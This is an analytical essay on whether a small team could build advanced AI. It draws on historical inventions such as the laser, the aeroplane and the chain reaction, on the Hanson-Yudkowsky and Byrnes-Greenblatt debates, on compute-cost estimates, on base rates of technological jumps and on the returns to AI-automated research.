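A laser uses light to trigger more light. An outside source of energy first excites the atoms in a crystal or gas. Light of the right colour then makes these atoms release more light of the same colour, and mirrors at each end send it back through them. The beam grows only if the light gains more on each trip than it loses, so a laser has a threshold, much like a nuclear pile.

The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the principle of the laser in 1958, and several laboratories began trying to build one. Bell Labs, the research arm of America's telephone monopoly, had far more resources than most. A smaller company called TRG had about $1 million from the Department of Defense, but secrecy rules kept its own laser pioneer, Gordon Gould, away from much of the work. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960, working with a very small team at Hughes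 Research Laboratories in California.

Maiman's device was a small rod of synthetic ruby inside a coiled photographic flash lamp. Many specialists had dismissed ruby, partly because an earlier measurement suggested that it wasted nearly all the light it absorbed. Maiman repeated the measurement and found that ruby wasted very little.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a review for AI Impacts, attributes Maiman's success partly to a modest goal. Maiman's rivals were working on designs that had more obvious uses but were much harder to get right. Some wanted a continuous beam, while the ruby laser gave only brief pulses. Someone who only wants to show that a device can work can ignore efficiency, size and reliability.

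Maiman's lead was shorter than it looks. Bell Labs had a continuous gas laser working by the end of the same year, so without him the world would probably have waited only months longer for a laser. The Wrights' lead lasted longer. By 1905 they were flying 24 miles, when other inventors were lucky to manage 300 feet. But details of their aircraft became widely available in 1906, and by 1909 several others had caught up.

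### First versions are usually poor

Korzekwa found that the first version of a major technology almost always has little practical value. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a short message and failed completely after three weeks. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient, and the first laser, built by Maiman, didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

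The review suggests that small groups succeeded quickly because a team trying to reach a milestone improves whatever the milestone requires and gives up other things in exchange. For example, the designers who got a First World War bomber across the Atlantic concentrated on range and didn't need it to carry bombs. The plane crash-landed in Ireland.

Improvement after the first version is often fast. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the laser arrived, it doubled about every six months for more than fifteen years, a roughly billionfold increase. Doctors were using lasers for eye surgery within 18 months of the laser's arrival. Korzekwa also found that experts tend to disagree about which methods will work until one does. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected their first bomb to fail entirely.

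The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the pattern of poor first versions, because the first one the Americans used destroyed a city. Korzekwa attributes this to the scientists being in a hurry, having to work in secret, and having so little uranium and plutonium that building a crude device first would have been wasteful. They solved the practical problems in advance instead. Korzekwa infers that an early version of an important AI capability could also be dangerous if a government spent billions of dollars on it under similar pressure.

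Criticality probably also explains part of the exception. Using a tenth of the necessary material would not produce a feeble atomic bomb, because no explosive chain reaction would start, whereas a bad telegraph cable still carries some messages. A crude bomb would probably have been too large and heavy for an aircraft, rather than too weak.

These patterns are tentative. Korzekwa did not test them statistically and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Most of the cases came from an AI Impacts project on discontinuities. Members of the public suggested candidates, and researchers favoured those with a clear measure of progress. This selects for inventions whose first success was dramatic. Guns and computers, which improved more gradually, might suggest different lessons, and AI may turn out to be more like them.

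The result also depends on what counts as a first version. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was commercially useful for pumping water out of mines, so it was a fairly good first version. But if we start with the earlier engines of Thomas Savery and Denis Papin, or with the steam-powered toys of ancient Greece, the first version was terrible.

### A checklist for small-group success

The three cases suggest four questions about any technology a small group hopes to build. The bomb is a useful contrast because it came from the same science as Fermi's pile.

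| Question | Aeroplane | Chain reaction | Laser | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is only one idea missing? | No, but the problems were few and separable | Yes, until the discovery of fission | Nearly: a suitable material | No |
| Are tests cheap and fast? | Yes, with a wind tunnel and gliders | Partly: measurements were quick but materials were expensive | Yes | No: there was enough material for only a few devices |
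| Is success easy to recognise? | Yes: the machine flies under control | Yes: the reaction keeps itself going | Yes: the light changes sharply above the threshold | Yes |
| Have others already made the components? | Mostly | No: suppliers had to purify graphite and uranium in bulk | Yes: ruby and flash lamps | No |

Apart from the bomb, the chain reaction meets the fewest of these conditions and took the most people and money. This is roughly what we would expect if the conditions mattered, but four cases can't establish much, especially when the conditions were drawn from those same cases.

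The Wrights needed a control system, a better wing and an efficient propeller, although people often describe a breakthrough as one missing idea. They succeeded because they could work on each problem separately. A small group has a harder time when it can't tell whether one part works until all the others do.

Cheap tests also need a clear sign of success, which Cyc lacked. The Wrights measured lift, which a wing needs to fly. They could have had the same problem as Cyc if they had instead judged their wings by how closely the wings matched Lilienthal's published tables.

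All four answers can also change with time. A team using the Wrights' method in 1850 would have had to invent a light petrol engine or stop at gliders. Much of a small group's skill, or luck, is in starting soon after the last difficult component becomes available.

### Counting the groups that failed

Many of the inventors who failed met most of the same conditions. Lilienthal's competitors had access to the same engines and publications as the Wrights, and they could tell just as easily whether an aircraft flew. Bradshaw and Lienert count 39 aircraft that other inventors tested up to 1906, of which only four flew farther than 300 feet. They mention as many as 25 more attempts that were too poorly recorded to include, and few of those would have reached 50 feet.

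Some of the failures were expensive. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, spent £20,000 on a four-ton steam-powered aircraft with a wingspan of over a hundred feet. In its first test, in 1894, it rose two feet, broke a guard rail and never flew again.

These figures count aircraft, and some inventors built several, so they don't give the success rate per team. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) includes data on more than 270 newcomers to aeronautics between 1880 and 1905, many of whom worked on balloons. The Wrights were therefore two people among roughly a few hundred. Only a handful of laboratories raced to build a laser, so each had a better chance, but they joined after Schawlow and Townes had explained how a laser could work.

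The chance that some small group will succeed can be high even when each group's chance is low. If 100 groups each have an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A government that wants to avoid a surprise should consider this combined chance, even though the 2% is the relevant figure for an investor choosing one group.

Real groups are rarely independent, though. They read the same papers, copy one another's designs and wait for the same components. Before the discovery of fission, a hundred groups testing beryllium, as Szilard did, would all have failed, and more groups would hardly have helped.

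## Testing the argument that a small team could build advanced AI

Small groups built the first aeroplane and the first laser because they could test their ideas cheaply and other people had already made most of the parts. Some people expect advanced AI to be like this. Their argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence depends on a fairly simple method.
2. Today's AI systems do not use that method.
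3. Finding it takes insight more than labour.
4. Running it takes little compute.
5. Little work separates the first impressive version from a very capable one.

If all five claims are true, a few people with modest equipment could build AGI. They could then build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, before most of the world had noticed their project. But the claims are separate, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

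### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November 2008, Robin Hanson asked blog readers to imagine a company called UberTool. It has tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars improving them in secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, bursts of mutual improvement had substantially changed the world's economic growth at most three times in history. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the post and the long argument that followed.

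The nearest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help a team make better tools. By 1968 his team had built a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, which he showed to a thousand computer professionals. If a head start in self-improving tools could let a small team overtake everyone else, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

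Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Most tools need a few big ideas and "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought an AI project would have an advantage over Engelbart's because its results would feed back into the project more quickly. Engelbart's tools helped engineers share their work but didn't change the engineers' brains, whereas an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. This is a real difference, but Engelbart's case is still a warning. Although he was right about how people would use computers, it took much larger organisations to turn his ideas into products that most people could buy.

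In 2011 the two debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. Yudkowsky called his scenario "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In it, a small team would combine published research with some deep insights of its own to build an AI that could reprogram itself. He thought this would take good people and good methods, rather than a large staff or a lot of computers. He guessed that about ten insights were still missing, each roughly as important as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, but admitted that this number was mostly intuition.

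Hanson compared the idea of a small team building advanced AI to Captain Nemo, who in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* invents submarines and nuclear weapons on an island with a few helpers. He argued that real inventors on an island would fall behind because everyone else would share improvements. Hanson still thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and was glad that someone was working on it.

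Much of their disagreement was about whether a mind's power comes from its architecture (its basic design) or its content (the knowledge, routines and strategies it has picked up). Hanson imagined a planner who builds a city in the desert with better roads and pipes than New York's. Few people would move there, because New York's main advantage is all the people already in it, doing many different things. Similarly, he argued, an AI with a clever design but little knowledge would be far behind the rest of the world.

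Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, yet they don't do science. People and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, too little time for evolution to add much complex machinery. He concluded that a small change in design can make an enormous difference. Hanson thought the change might simply have let people pass on culture, in which case most of the difference came from what they accumulated afterwards.

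Later language models support parts of both positions. They learned from text that many millions of people wrote, so Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. But nobody had to enter that content by hand, the way Lenat's team did with Cyc. This fits Yudkowsky's 2011 claim that an AI could absorb content from the internet very quickly.

### Byrnes's version of the argument

In June 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, published the fullest recent version of the argument, *Foom & Doom 1*. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) Byrnes expects researchers to discover a learning method that works more like the brain than language models do. He does not expect language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, ever to become superintelligent.

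Byrnes's evidence that this method exists is the human brain. He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, people have developed farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can usually learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, with no change to the brain's design. Byrnes expects AGI to learn new jobs the same way.

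Byrnes also expects the last stage to take very little work. He guesses that once the new method does something impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most ten people working for three years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, involves millions of person-years to cross the same gap. Both scenarios end quickly, but *AI 2027* assumes that an enormous research effort makes fast progress on a hard task, while Byrnes assumes the task is easy.

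Byrnes estimates that at most two years would pass between the time when the new method seems irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. He doesn't rule out a single training run that passes through both stages in the same week.

Byrnes's claim about a small team concerns the end of a long search. He says that the first impressive result takes a lot of work, and he tentatively expected the new method to arrive in 5 to 25 years. Decades of brain and AI research would come before the small team's work, much as a century of aeronautics came before the Wrights. He could therefore be right about the small team even if AGI takes as long to build as other hard technologies.

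### Is the brain proof of a simple method?

The genome argument starts from the size of human DNA, which has about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to store, which makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky used this figure in the 2011 debate and added that at least 90% of the DNA was almost certainly junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, an operating system of the time.

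This is good evidence that the instructions are short, but weaker evidence that anyone will find them soon. A random twelve-character password is short, but guessing it could take a computer centuries. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain. Byrnes himself points out that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

A short method can also have many parts. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested that the brain might depend on, say, 20 separate innovations, which would easily fit in the genome. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful when it appeared. Researchers who had found only some of them might have a useful but limited AI, and would still have to find the rest.

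Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines, all of which worked. But someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. If AI researchers copy the brain this way, success could come suddenly, even though evolution built the brain gradually. We can't tell from the size of the genome whether sudden or gradual success is more likely.

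A commenter raised a new version of Hanson's point about content, arguing that a brain needs years of teaching before it can do much. The commenter knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without human contact. Byrnes pointed to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language and created their own. This shows that brains can produce new content, although the children did it as a group.

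### Is the method still missing?

The simple method may already be in use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied in detail to *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core ideas behind much of a modern language model. Another commenter noted that several newer designs match the transformer, the standard design for language models, but none is substantially better. The commenter inferred that most progress comes from making models bigger, so there may be no better design to find. A third replied that all these designs might share a limitation that a different approach would avoid.

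Greenblatt gave odds of about 65% that, if AGI arrives before 2035, it will come basically from scaling up language models. He said he had not considered this view very well and might change it substantially.

Some of what Byrnes wrote about language models in 2025 now looks wrong. He thought that learning from human text naturally limited them to existing human knowledge, but in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude went beyond that knowledge by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines or programming software, and not to become independent researchers. OpenAI's agents now complete many of the shorter research tasks people give them, which no search engine can do.

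Later results have not contradicted his main claim. He gave the example that AI could not found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. None of the models Hong tested in November 2026 met Epoch's standard for an employee, so they are probably a long way from running a large company alone.

By early 2026 Byrnes had stopped saying that language models would plateau, and he supposed that their abilities would have surprised him. He still thought they would fail if they had to spend years building new ideas on top of other new ideas. He imagined sealing millions of copies of a model in a box for thousands of years with no outside data. People in a similar position invented language, science and the modern economy, and he did not think the models could. Nobody can run that test, but a company could run a shorter one by checking whether a model keeps improving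 over six months in an unfamiliar job.

### Why has nobody found it already?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, gave the best-known reply to the idea that insight matters more than labour. He argues that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people try many approaches to it. They find the easy gains early, and after that progress mostly comes in small steps. Companies spend many billions of dollars a year on AI, so a small team is unlikely to find an enormous gain that everyone else has missed. Christiano adds that the same argument about one missing idea would apply to better solar panels, rockets or fusion reactors, and that progress in such fields is rarely abrupt.

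He also considers what happens if somebody does find a new method. Its first version is usually worse than the existing technology and needs work to catch up. People in a small field may ignore it until it overtakes the existing technology, but people in a large field usually notice and invest well before that. The team then gets money, new colleagues and competitors, and is no longer small.

The weak point in this reply is that it depends on how we define a field. In 1903 flight was a fairly crowded field if we include balloons and airships, but far fewer people were working on powered aeroplanes. Similarly, AI as a whole is certainly crowded, but the kind of brain-like learning Byrnes has in mind may not be. Still, a fair test has to count the small fields that produced nothing. Christiano did not consider the matter settled, and gave a probability of perhaps 10–20% to the kind of sudden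 change Yudkowsky expects.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are "rather rare" in technologies with extreme profit potential. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Suitcases and baseball bats show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but hardly anyone was spending large sums to find those ideas. Bitcoin is closer to AI because cryptographers had wanted digital cash for years, though there were few of them. The nuclear chain reaction is the closest match, but Szilard could not have made it work before other scientists discovered fission. Byrnes accepts this and argues that AI researchers may also be waiting for a missing piece of knowledge. He is right that a decisive discovery can come late, but it may still be expensive to use,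 as fission was.

Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He thought the proof might turn out to be elegant. The hypothesis stayed open for more than 160 years, so it still illustrates how long a much-wanted idea can take. But the mathematician who proved it used a model that a large company had built, so it is a poor example of what a few people can do with little equipment.

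Greenblatt treats the rise in AI spending itself as evidence for gradual progress. People who expected gradual progress predicted huge investment before AI transformed the world, while people who thought a small team could build advanced AI predicted almost nothing about investment. He estimated a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1, meaning that the rise in spending is about twice as probable if the gradual view is right as it is if the small-team view is right.

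Suppose someone gave the small-team view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before seeing any of this spending. The evidence halves those odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Someone who began at 90%, or 9 to 1, ends up at 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Spending on AI would have to be much stronger evidence than Greenblatt thinks to bring these two estimates close together.

### How much compute would the method need?

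A small team can build the system only if the method runs on equipment the team can afford. Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train and run a human-level AI. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. His benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10^22.

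In practice, he expects researchers to use more than a gaming chip, perhaps ten H100 data-centre chips. If each performs about 10^15 operations a second, ten would finish in two million seconds, or a little over three weeks.

A commenter estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. The table applies the same price per operation to other amounts of computation. It also shows the cost of 100 training runs, because researchers seldom succeed on the first.

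| Compute needed for training | One run | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess (2 × 10^22 operations) | $13,000 | $1.3 million |
| One human lifetime (3 × 10^23) | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 1,000 human lifetimes (3 × 10^26) | $200 million | $20 billion |

The 1,000 lifetimes come from Greenblatt's reply. He expects early versions of any new method to be less efficient than the brain, perhaps 1,000 times less, because making a method efficient also takes research. A company with a huge cluster of chips could then use the method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

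If Greenblatt is right about this, a small team could come up with the idea but could not build the system. Its members would have to publish the idea, sell it or join a large company, which would then build the first AGI. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such an AI once the method became known, and governments could not control the technology by monitoring the largest data centres.

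We can't settle the question from past language models, because a different method could need a very different amount of compute. Prices will also change, and the same commenter expected the compute for one human lifetime to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A run using 1,000 lifetimes of compute would then cost $30 million instead of $200 million, and a well-funded start-up could afford $30 million. So even if a small team can't afford the method today, it might be able to in the 2030s.

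### From the first version to superintelligence

Byrnes supports the idea of a short final stage with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond human level took very little more. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AI. It could not start by copying human text, so it would have to work its way up to human understanding, and a method that can get that far should be able to go further. Developers could also run the AI faster and make many copies of it.

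Greenblatt draws a different conclusion from the same program. He measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely people differ (only about 2% of people are more than two standard deviations above average). A skilled Go player is perhaps 2 above the median, and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5, so the climb is 5.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s standard deviations, the whole climb multiplies the compute by

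10^(5.5/s)

For AlphaZero, Greenblatt put s at perhaps 2 to 4, which gives an increase of 24 to 560 times. His own rougher range was 30 to 300 times. But he expects s to be about 1.2 when AI systems match the best people, which gives an increase of about 38,000 times. At that rate, a system that cost $13,000 to train to the level of a skilled person would cost about half a billion dollars to make strongly superhuman, unless better algorithms reduced the cost.

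He also points out that the central idea behind language models is short, but turning it into today's systems took years of research. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes answered that people exaggerate how much of this progress came from a long series of better algorithms. To the extent that it did, he thinks this was because language models depend on large amounts of data and compute, which brain-like AI would not. This answer holds only if brain-like AI needs little compute. Otherwise, the final stage could be long as well as expensive.

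Greenblatt also expects researchers to combine an unfinished version of the new method with language models, which would make progress more gradual because the unfinished version would be useful sooner. Byrnes doubts that combining them would help, because he thinks a built-in tendency to copy would get in the way of learning. For example, someone who hears a sentence they don't understand learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it.

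Byrnes challenges his critics to name something that would let the method produce impressive results but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Reliability is one possibility, since rare situations held back driverless cars for years after they could handle ordinary driving. An AI that learns quickly could still need a long time to encounter the rare situations that matter in medicine, law or running a company. Byrnes could reply that a quick learner would handle those situations as they came up, as a new employee does.

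### Which premises the conclusion needs

"A small team could build advanced AI" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that a small team could discover the key idea, which requires only that the idea is still missing and that insight matters more than labour. A stronger claim is that a small team could build the first AGI, which also requires a method that needs little compute. The strongest is that the team could reach superintelligence before anyone else can respond, which also requires the final stage to be short. None of these claims strictly requires intelligence to be simple, but its simplicity is the main reason to believe the other conditions hold.

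Moderate disagreements about the premises of this argument can produce a very large disagreement about its conclusion. As an illustration, suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the method is missing, a 50% chance that finding it mainly takes insight, a 40% chance that it needs little compute, and a 50% chance that the final stage is short, with each estimate assuming that the earlier premises hold. Multiplying these estimates in order gives a 30% chance that a small team could find the idea, a 12% chance that it could build AGI, and a 6% chance that it could reach superintelligence before others respond. Someone who put each premise at 90% would get 81%, 73% and 66%.

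Greenblatt assessed a narrower claim, that a team with less compute than 32 H100 chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. His own estimate was about 3%, or slightly more if he deferred to people who think it more likely. A team that took a year would not count, so 3% is too low as an estimate for small teams in general.

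Researchers can look for evidence on all five premises before anyone builds AGI:

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence depends on a simple method | Neuroscientists agree on how the cortex learns, and a short program based on their theory learns as well as an animal | Each part of the cortex turns out to need its own special mechanism |
| Today's AI does not use it | Language models keep passing harder exams but stop improving after a few weeks in an unfamiliar job | A language model works in a new field for months and keeps adding to it without new data from people |
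| Finding it takes insight more than labour | A little-known group publishes a method that beats the leading models at something valuable | New methods keep arriving as small gains, mostly from large teams |
| It needs little compute | A program learns a language on a few chips from as many words as a child hears | Each major advance needs a larger training run than the last |
| The final stage is short | A new method goes from toy problems to expert work in many fields within months | A new method becomes useful, then stays at the level of an ordinary worker for years |

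Byrnes's version is hard to test, partly because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before superintelligence. The lack of an impressive rival to language models today is therefore only weak evidence against him. Further progress by language models would be stronger evidence against him. If they become AGI first, a small team might still discover a better method later, but it would be competing with AGI systems that could look for the same method.

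## Testing other arguments that AI is an exception

Besides the claim that a small team could build AI, people give other reasons to expect it to break the historical pattern: software can be copied for free, a modest change in brains separates apes from humans, and AI could take over the research that improves it. We can test each argument by asking whether it would have applied equally well to technologies already in the record. If so, the base rate already includes its effect, and adjusting the forecast for it would count it twice. Similarly, a builder who promises to finish a kitchen early because the team works hard gives the family no reason to plan for less than eleven weeks, since the neighbours' builders presumably worked hard too.

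The argument that easy copying makes AI an exception fails this test. The argument is that the first AGI may take decades to develop, but its owners could run it on a million computers within days, so the world's supply of intelligence would leap. AI Impacts replies that nearly every product takes far more effort to develop than to reproduce, and that every program is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore only enlarges a jump that already exists. If the first AGI is only a little better than the AI systems already running on those computers, copying it will not change much.

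The answer can depend on which base rate we use. A record of software products includes the effect of free copying, while a record of fusion reactors does not. But free copying makes little difference to how long AGI will take, because nobody can copy a program that doesn't exist yet. An argument that passes the test may still be wrong or too weak to matter.

### How often technologies jump

Many of these arguments are about suddenness, so we need to know how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the largest count. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it has added 200 units, which would have taken a hundred years at that rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump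 is worth 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the price of books and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead of schedule, though many of these trends were too noisy or patchy to establish the schedule with confidence. Only ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a jump. That share is roughly an upper limit, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

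On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any one year, or about 2% over twenty years. But such jumps made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 14% figure is probably more useful for AI, because AI has been improving much faster than most technologies did in most of the centuries covered.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also found that jumps were more common in single features than in overall performance. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, while the previous record the paper found was about one mile. But its payload was small, and its crew could barely aim it at anything smaller than a city. This makes a sudden leap in AI more likely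 on one test than in general usefulness.

The investigation included only two AI trends, chess program ratings and image recognition error rates. Neither contained a jump of ten years, although the image data covered a very short period. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

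### Apes, simple ideas and thresholds

Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees is that a small change in brains had an enormous effect. The argument passes the test because it is specifically about intelligence and could not have been made about steamships.

The argument's weakness is its evidence, the comparison between humans and apes. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than skill at physics, so AI Impacts suggests that human ancestors may have improved steadily at what evolution rewarded while their scientific ability appeared suddenly as a side effect. AI developers work on scientific ability deliberately, so they should pass through the intermediate stages. AI Impacts also raises Hanson's point that culture may explain much of the difference between humans and apes. Neither reply rules out a jump, but both make the comparison a poor guide to its size.

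Byrnes and others have argued in detail that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. This argument does worse on the test, because people have invented many simple things before, yet large jumps are rare. To pass, it needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and that such inventions tend to cause jumps. And if researchers already have the algorithm, as some of Byrnes's critics think, the remaining progress would normally be gradual.

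**Payoff thresholds** are points where a small technical improvement makes a technology much more valuable. If a boat can almost reach the next island, a slight improvement can make it far more useful to someone who wants to go there. The same may be true of an AI system that can almost replace an engineer.

AI Impacts answers that investment rises until it has used up most of a jump in value, and illustrates this with a hypothetical gun. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at 500 metres a second, and current guns manage 100. Manufacturers can see that the faster gun would sell for a hundred times the price, so they will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. When somebody succeeds, bullet speed jumps, but value for money hardly changes because buyers pay a much higher price for the better gun.

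Nuclear weapons fit this reply fairly well. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, pound for pound. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts also estimated the cost of achieving the same destructive effect, and atomic bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives.

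The reply assumes that investors see the threshold coming and that money can buy the missing progress, which won't always be true. Some thresholds have caused real jumps. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years after the Wrights' first flight without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Something similar might happen if AI systems keep improving at every part of a job before they can work unsupervised for a month. But the historical record already includes such thresholds, so they are no reason to expect more jumps in AI than in other technologies. Jumps of this kind can also be easier to foresee than others. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets in the 1950s could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

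A version of the argument more specific to AI puts the threshold at human level. On this view, employers hire people while AI is slightly worse and switch once it is slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. The switch would then happen one task at a time, as it has so far in AI research.

### When AI does the research

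In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as a question about returns on investment, asking whether an AI system that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains enough to make the next improvement at least as quickly. Like a nuclear chain reaction, the process could fade or grow depending on which side of a threshold it falls.

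The self-improvement argument partly passes the test. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and by 2013 a processor could have more than two billion transistors, far too many to lay out by hand. The record of computing already reflects that help. AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. But people still did most of the thinking in these earlier loops, and hardly any earlier technology could have replaced them, so progress depended on how many researchers there were and how quickly they worked.

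#### A loop that dies out and a loop that accelerates

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a simple example to show what decides the outcome. A laboratory has a fixed set of computers that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the one before, three times as many in the first loop below and 1.5 times as many in the second.

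| Doubling | AI researchers | First loop: papers needed | First loop: time | Second loop: papers needed | Second loop: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 10th | 512 | 39,366 | 6.4 years | 77 | 4.6 days |

Improvements get harder to find in both loops. The first slows down because the difficulty triples each time while the workforce only doubles. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total. That would mean infinite progress by the end of the eighth month, so physical limits would have to slow the loop before then.

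Eth and Davidson summarise the returns to research in one number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady pace. Above 1 they speed up, and below 1 they slow down. The first loop in the table has an r of about 0.6 and the second about 1.7.

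Even a loop that is dying out can be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems when they wrote, including the gains from more and better chips.

#### What the evidence suggests about r

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that improvements get harder. It examines Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, and finds that maintaining this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

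This finding is compatible with an accelerating loop, though people sometimes treat it as proof that self-improvement must die out. Over about forty years, the number of transistors doubled some twenty times, while research increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes nearly five doublings of the result for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5, which is far above the threshold even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for the price of computing power, about 7 over the long run and 5 for graphics chips since 2006. They warn that these may be too high, since cheaper mass production also contributed.

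A loop in chip design would have to wait for factories, so Eth and Davidson concentrate on software. Estimates for software are lower and less certain. Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related kinds of software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure efficiency and don't count wholly new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their guess for AI software to between 1 and 4.

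But researchers had more and more computers during the years these figures cover, so much of the progress that seems to come from their effort may have come from running more and larger experiments. Suppose an experiment takes two days to design and program, then five days to run. If AI does the design and programming a hundred times faster, the total only falls from seven days to just over five. To go much faster, the laboratory needs either more compute or experiments that require less of it.

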